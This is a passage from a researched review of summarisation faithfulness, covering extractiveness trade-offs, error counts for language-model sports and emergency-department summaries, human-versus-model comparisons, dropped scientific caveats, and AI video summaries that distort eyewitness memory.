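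The researchers concluded that models at the time could not use more new wording without becoming less faithful. The difference between the datasets fits this conclusion, though XSum's unsupported references also contribute to the difference. The pattern is weaker within CNN/DailyMail, where the pretrained transformer used three times as much new wording as the pointer-generator and was far more faithful. A better model can therefore improve on both.

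Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, compared systems at equal levels of copying. They sorted the training examples by the share of each reference's words that appear in its source, divided them into quarters, and trained a separate BART model on each. On Gigaword, the model trained on the quarter with the least overlap took 50% of its words from the source, and raters judged 72% of its summaries faithful. The model trained on the quarter with the most overlap took 87% of its words from the source, and raters judged 89% of its summaries faithful. These models used no technique for avoiding errors, so their results show how much faithfulness to expect from a given amount of copying.

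The table below compares several systems with this standard on Gigaword. The expected figures are estimates, from straight lines drawn between the results of the four models:

| System | Words found in the source | Faithful | Expected at that level of copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
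| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

DAE training ignores any reference words that a detector labels unsupported. The selector, a kind of reranker, takes one summary from each of the four models, discards those that a fine-tuned version of FactCC rejects, and keeps the one with the most new wording.

Only the selector beat the standard on both Gigaword and WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles. DAE training beat it only on WikiHow, and loss truncation beat it on neither. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that earlier methods had improved mainly by copying more, but their Gigaword figures support a slightly different conclusion. Loss truncation scored 3.8 points higher than ordinary BART on faithfulness, and its extra copying would account for only about 0.6 of those points. Still, training on more extractive examples could have produced at least as large an improvement. With 200 summaries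 per system, gaps of one to three points, including the selector's advantage, could be due to chance.

The researchers also used human judgements to select the most reworded summary that people considered faithful. These selections scored 98%, with only 64% of their words coming from the source. At least one of the four models nearly always produced an acceptable summary, so the limiting factor was the detector's ability to recognise it.

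Among the other remedies, the objection is strongest for the pointer-generator, which copied 35% of its sentences whole, compared with 1.3% in the human references. It is weaker for the entailment reward, which raised the share of words found in the article from 69% to 75% but left the average copied stretch at about one word. This increase is small compared with the doubling of supported summaries. Better accuracy may also explain some of the increase, since deleting an invented name raises the share of words that come from the source.

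### Remedies used with large language models

Someone who uses a language model through a company's service cannot change its design or training data, so the remedies that carry over most easily work on the prompt or the output. In their review of recent work, Wang and colleagues (2026) list revision, repeated refinement, reranking, and decoding methods that favour supported content. Their own selector works with any model that can write several drafts. AgenticSum, the 2026 system for clinical notes, also checks a draft's sentences against the source.

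Training with rewards is also still used, and not only for summarisers. Si and colleagues used it in 2025 to train the detector FaithLens, which could help a selector choose among drafts. The pointer-generator's separate copying mechanism is less relevant now because a standard language model can copy from its prompt without one.

There is little evidence that these remedies work on the newest models. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues applied selection to BART, PRIMERA (a summariser for groups of articles) and Llama-3-8B (a small model from 2024). They included the newer Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 only for comparison, without selection. Their detectors also gave very different scores to Qwen3.5-9B's CNN/DailyMail summaries, which scored 57 on MiniCheck and 99 on FaithLens. When detectors differ this much, a higher score from one of them is not enough to show that a remedy has made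 a current model more accurate.

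## Accuracy and completeness of summaries by large language models

Large language models can write a basketball report from a prompt, without training on RotoWire. Sundararajan and colleagues counted the errors in 180 such reports by Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024. The reports covered 30 professional games from December 2024 and January 2025. Using an adapted version of the protocol that Thomson and Reiter had applied to the older networks, they found 3,312 errors, or about 18 per report.

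The models received a log of every play in the game, usually more than 450 plays, instead of a box score. The log came in one of three formats. The first was unstructured text, which kept the original descriptions of the plays with only light cleaning. The second was a table with one row per play. The third was JSON, which labels every item. Its entry for a three-pointer by LeBron James, for example, listed the player, team, outcome, distance, points and running score separately.

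| Input | Length in tokens | Llama: errors per 100 words | Qwen: errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured text | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000–80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Both models made about two-thirds fewer errors from JSON than from unstructured text, even though the JSON was five or six times as long. The JSON's labels evidently helped more than the extra length hurt, probably because they left less for the model to work out. Many of the errors came from misreading events. For example, the models called a turnover a rebound, or said a team had cut the deficit when the score showed no such change.

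Sundararajan and colleagues report that the format explains over 80% of the variance in error rates, while the choice of model explains about 6%. These are partial figures, each calculated after setting the other effects aside, so they are not shares of one total. The study compared only two models of similar size and age, so it does not show that the format would matter more than the difference between a 2024 model and a 2026 one.

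In Thomson and Reiter's first study, the 2017 system averaged 20.3 errors per summary. The summaries averaged 289 words, so it made about 7 errors per 100 words. The 2024 models did little or no better than the 2017 system when given unstructured text, but made about 70% fewer errors per word when given JSON.

This comparison is loose because the tasks differ. The 2017 network received a box score that already contained every player's total. Llama would have to find all of James's baskets in the log and add them up to write that he scored 30 points. But the log shows the order of events, which the box score mostly lacks, so a language model could look up details that the older network could only guess.

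The categories of error are more informative than the totals. In the table below, the figures for the 2017 system come from the larger set of summaries that the Aberdeen annotators marked for the 2021 competition, and they assume the same average length of 289 words. The figures for the language models are averages over the three formats:

| Errors per 100 words | 2017 system | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
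|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Names | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Other words | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| All categories | 8.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Name errors fell by about two-thirds; many of the older ones were wrong guesses about the next game. Errors in words other than names fell least. About a third of Qwen's word errors and about a fifth of Llama's were unsupported opinions, such as calling a play a "pivotal moment".

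Even with JSON, a typical report by Llama contained about 9 errors and a typical report by Qwen about 11, far above Thomson and Reiter's limit of one error for a published sports story.

### Whether summarisation is solved

Such error counts fit poorly with the view, which gained ground in 2023, that language models had more or less solved summarisation. Pu and colleagues (2023) compared summaries written by people with those written by models that were given no examples to follow. According to the review of earlier work in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, readers preferred the models' summaries, and the researchers concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. The same review describes a milder result for news from Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose judges rated models' summaries as broadly comparable with new ones that professional freelancers wrote for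 the comparison.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, from June 2026, reports the opposite for much newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Its five datasets include very long documents, groups of documents, scientific work rewritten for general readers, and texts in 24 languages. For each source, three crowdworkers read one human summary and five by models, unlabelled and in random order. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality. The researchers repeated the evaluation with the five models as judges, excluding each model's judgments of its own summaries.

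| Comparison of human and model summaries | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the human summary, human raters | 66% to 90%, depending on the model |
| Comparisons won by the human summary, language-model judges | 70% to 95%, depending on the model |
| Human lead in informativeness and faithfulness, human raters | 0.17 to 0.51 points |
| Lead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in coherence, human raters | 0.13 to 0.25 points |

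A win rate of 90% is compatible with rating gaps that are never much more than half a point, because a ranking records which summary is better but not by how much. If the human summary averaged 4.3 and the model's 4.1 for every source, the human summary could win every comparison.

#### Why the studies disagree

The models improved between 2023 and 2026, so the reversal must come from how the researchers designed the studies. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* attributes it mainly to the use of a single overall preference. A reader can judge fluency from the summary alone but has to check the source to judge accuracy and completeness, so someone who only picks a favourite may reward fluency.

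That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the human summaries' win rates of 66% to 90% also come from overall rankings. Perhaps the raters focused more on content because they also had to score informativeness and faithfulness.

A second explanation is that checking summaries only against the source penalises human writers for adding true information. In this study, however, this made less difference than one might expect. When the researchers checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries fell below the average of the five models on only one of the five datasets, the scientific texts for general readers, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms.

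The quality of the human summaries matters too. Many reference summaries are newspaper highlights or introductions, which were not written for comparison with a model's summary. When *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* added newly written human summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. New summaries also ensure that no model had seen the human version in training. But Zhang and colleagues used new summaries too and found models and humans about level, so the source texts probably matter. A news article is fairly easy to summarise, whereas a model has many more chances to miss something in a very long document or a group of documents.

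Crowdworkers may have based some of the 2026 faithfulness ratings on a partial reading, because checking a summary against a very long document takes hours, as the *FABLES* study of novels showed. Separate checks of individual claims also favoured the human summaries, so partial reading alone is less likely to explain the result.

#### How the wording differs

The same study also measured the language of the summaries, and the differences it found may explain why the models' summaries seem more coherent. Human writers used a more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more modifiers per noun. Models repeated the same terms and wrote simpler sentences, which makes a text easier to follow but leaves less information in each sentence.

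Models also kept closer to the order of the source than human writers, who are more likely to move the main result to the front or combine points from different chapters. Following the original order is safer because it avoids joining facts that don't belong together, but it gives readers less help in seeing which facts matter. These patterns held across all five datasets, but the measurements don't establish that the patterns caused the raters' preferences.

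### Medical records

In medicine, too, some comparisons with experts favour the models. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites work by Van Veen and colleagues on radiology reports and clinical records, in which the model's summary was comparable with a medical expert's in 45% of cases and better in another 36%. Doctors who rely on these summaries also need to know how often they contain mistakes, and what kind.

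Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted errors in summaries of 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. The June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each worked from one doctor's note of about 800 words per visit, with a prompt that told them not to add information. Two trainee emergency doctors reviewed each summary and settled their differences by discussion, with a senior doctor available if they could not agree.

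The study calls intrinsic hallucinations "inaccuracies" and uses "hallucination" only for extrinsic ones, where the note doesn't contain the right answer.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Summaries with a relevant omission | 50% | 47% |
| Summaries with no errors | 10% | 33% |
| Median length in words | 370 | 235 |

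GPT-4 was much better than the older model at reporting what the note contained, somewhat better at not adding to it, and hardly better at including everything relevant. Its summaries were over a third shorter, so it covered the important content more efficiently, but nearly half of them still lacked something the doctors wanted.

#### Filling gaps in the note

GPT-4's hallucination rate is partly due to redactions in the test notes. The hospital had removed identifying details to protect patients, and this sometimes removed medical information as well. Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues sorted by type, 15 were guesses at redacted text. In one case, GPT-4 filled the gap with "headache".

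A doctor using such a tool on an ordinary note would not encounter these redaction gaps. But removing the 15 hallucinations linked to them could clear at most 15 summaries, so at least 27% would still have contained a hallucination. The true figure might be a little lower if redaction also caused some of the other types. For example, the model added advice on when to return to the hospital in seven cases, and at least one reviewer noted only that the visible part of the note contained no such advice, so the redacted part may have included it.

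Most of the remaining hallucinations are details that discharge summaries usually include. GPT-4 invented follow-up appointments with specialists in 11 cases and with the patient's own doctor in another three. It also told patients to continue their medicines when the note gave no such instruction. These inventions resemble the basketball networks' guesses about the next game, but GPT-4's prompt had expressly forbidden additions.

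#### Which errors could do harm

A senior emergency doctor scored every GPT-4 error for the harm it could cause, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average score was 0.57. Hallucinations, the most common complaint about language models, averaged 0.42, lower than omissions (0.67) and inaccuracies (0.70).

An average can hide a few serious errors among many trivial ones, and three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. The worst, a hallucination, scored 6. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was a migraine. This was another guess at redacted text, so it might not have happened with the complete note.

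The other two were omissions, which redaction does not explain. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency procedure for a suspected stroke, and another left out a patient's measured eye pressure. Elsewhere GPT-4 omitted a heart murmur, a laceration and the concern that a patient had overdosed on paracetamol. A doctor checking the summary might notice an odd appointment with a rheumatologist, but would see nothing in the text that would lead them to look for a missing eye pressure.

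One doctor assigned the scores, which rate possible harm. Nobody tracked what happened to patients, and in normal use a doctor would have reviewed the drafts first.

#### Comparison with doctors' own notes

Williams and colleagues did not count the errors in summaries by doctors, so their figures don't show whether GPT-4 was worse than a person. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* makes this comparison for the notes that emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to another team. Each side received 150 ratings per quality on a scale from 1 to 5:

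| | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

Physicians' notes scored higher than the model's on every measure, but the gap in completeness was small compared with the others. Both sets of notes evidently left things out. The averages understate the difference in correctness because most ratings were near the top of the scale. Physicians' notes received the top mark 91% of the time, and the model's notes 65% of the time.

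The widest gap in this table is in readability, where the physicians did better. The crowdworkers found the reverse for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Clinicians probably mean something different by "readable", namely that a note is quick to scan and leaves out whatever the next team doesn't need. So it is risky to assume that models always do better on style and fall short only on content.

#### Why medical error rates vary so widely

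Reported rates of hallucination in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models and tasks. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, four models hallucinated in 23% to 25% of their results when summarising reports on stroke operations to remove a clot from an artery. Two of them, Mistral-7B and BioMistral-7B, are small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

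Of these hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side of the body for the affected vessel, and another 31% named the wrong vessel as the one reopened. The reports repeat the same few terms for sides and vessels, and the researchers suspect that this led the models to combine them wrongly. Williams and colleagues would have classed a wrong side as an inaccuracy if the report gave the right one, so GPT-4's 42% and these models' 23% to 25% measure different things.

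Whether errors are counted per sentence or per summary can affect the reported rate even more. Suppose that 1.5% of a model's sentences contain a hallucination and that errors occur independently. Then about 26% of its 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one ($1 - 0.985^{20} \approx 0.26$). A company and a critic could therefore report very different rates for the same summaries, and both would be accurate.

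An error rate also doesn't measure the consequences of the errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) propose a way to classify errors, a procedure for comparing successive versions of a system, and a separate assessment of the harm that errors could do. Most of them work for Tortus AI, and they developed the framework on their own system for generating documents.

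*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. Only two tested a model on data from institutions or patients not involved in its development. Half used data from intensive care, and 87% processed only English text. A hospital considering one of these tools would find little published evidence of how it performs on records like its own.

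### Missing qualifications in summaries of science

Whereas the emergency summaries omitted facts, a summary of a scientific paper can do as much damage by omitting the qualifiers that limit a finding. According to *The summary that ate the caveat*, a web article about omissions in AI summaries, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that language models' summaries were roughly five times more likely than experts' to omit such qualifiers. Newer models did this more often than older ones.

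Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial of 40 men under 50, and the summary reads "The drug lowers blood pressure." The summary omits who was tested and makes an unsupported claim, because the trial does not show that the drug works in women or in older men. If the summary used "lowered" instead of "lowers", the paper would arguably support it, but many readers would still draw the same general conclusion.

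Leaving out a detail can make a summary claim either less or more than its source. The model that Roit and colleagues trained to be faithful wrote "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida", which is safe because it claims less than the article. But dropping "in men under 50" from a finding makes the summary claim more than the paper does. A system trained simply to be less specific could therefore become more accurate about news and less accurate about science.

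Summaries do not necessarily improve in every respect as models do. When summarising emergency notes, GPT-4 was far more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but omitted relevant content almost as often. Dropped qualifiers may be a similar case, in which a model writes a cleaner, more confident sentence that no longer says what it should.

### Video summaries and witnesses' memory

Police forces in several American states use software to draft reports from body-camera audio. An officer who was at the scene can then correct the draft, which seems a stronger safeguard than review by someone who knows nothing about the events. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested both steps, using video instead of audio. They measured how well models summarised a clip of an accident and whether errors in a summary changed what people remembered of it.

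#### What the summaries missed

The researchers used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The main difference was the road sign, a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign (a British "give way" sign) in the other. They asked ChatGPT-5.5, a 2026 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model from 2025, for a factual and neutral summary of at least 300 words. Each model summarised each clip five times, giving 20 summaries.

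Every summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries with a critical inaccuracy | 65% |
| Summaries with a non-critical inaccuracy | 90% |
| Summaries with invented material | 60% |
| Central details omitted, on average | 51.6% |
| Summaries that did not mention the collision | 95% |

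Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision, including at least nine of the ten by ChatGPT-5.5, so the older, cheaper model can't be the only cause. Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions either, since a 300-word summary has ample room for the only important event in a 25-second clip. The minimum length may instead have encouraged the models to pad their summaries, some of which included pedestrians and vehicles that were not in the video.

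These results are weaker evidence about summarising documents, because the models were summarising video. A model that reads "the car hit a pedestrian" in a report and leaves it out has failed to recognise what matters, but a model that leaves a collision out of a video summary may never have detected it. The summaries do not show which failure occurred, although one said the pedestrian stayed out of the road, which suggests that the model misread the scene. The figures also come from two similar clips and one prompt, so they are a poor estimate of how often these models would fail on other videos.

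#### How errors affected memory

In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and then took a recognition test of 12 two-choice questions. The key question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

The researchers edited the models' summaries so that some people read about the correct sign and others about the wrong one. The experiment therefore tested the effect of one plausible error, not whether leaving out the collision would make people forget it.

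Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. This difference of about 39 percentage points is a very large effect for a single detail. People had not forgotten the clip in general, since 96.6% correctly remembered whether it took place by day or at night.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes this as accuracy being cut almost in half. That treats the group with the accurate summary as the baseline, but reading the right answer shortly before the test must have helped some of them. People given no summary would presumably have scored somewhere between the two groups, so the misleading summary probably lowered accuracy by less than the 39-point gap between them.

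It is also unclear how much the memories themselves had changed. The 44.8% figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two choices. Some people may have come to remember the wrong sign, some may have been left unsure, and others may have remembered the right one but trusted the written account over their own memory. Any of these would lead to the same false statement in a police report.

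The design dates back to at least 1978, when Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published experiments with 1,242 people who saw slides of a car accident at a junction and then received false information about the sign, as SmarterArticles recounts. The false information impaired memory more when people received it just before the test than when they received it immediately after the slides. In the 2026 experiment, people read the summary in the same session as the test, so the measured effect may be near the upper end of what such an error can cause. An officer who reads a draft and signs a statement straight afterwards would be in a similar position.

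#### Possible safeguards

Participants accepted the false detail about equally often whether the researchers told them that an AI system or a person had written the summary. According to Neuroscience News, neither familiarity with AI nor distrust of it made a difference. A warning label on a draft report would therefore probably do little by itself.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident, and the second part of the experiment followed 24 hours later. A conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), reports that errors in an AI-generated report could distort people's memory and perceptions of the incident. Two safeguards gave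 partial protection. One was having people actively review the material instead of just reading it.
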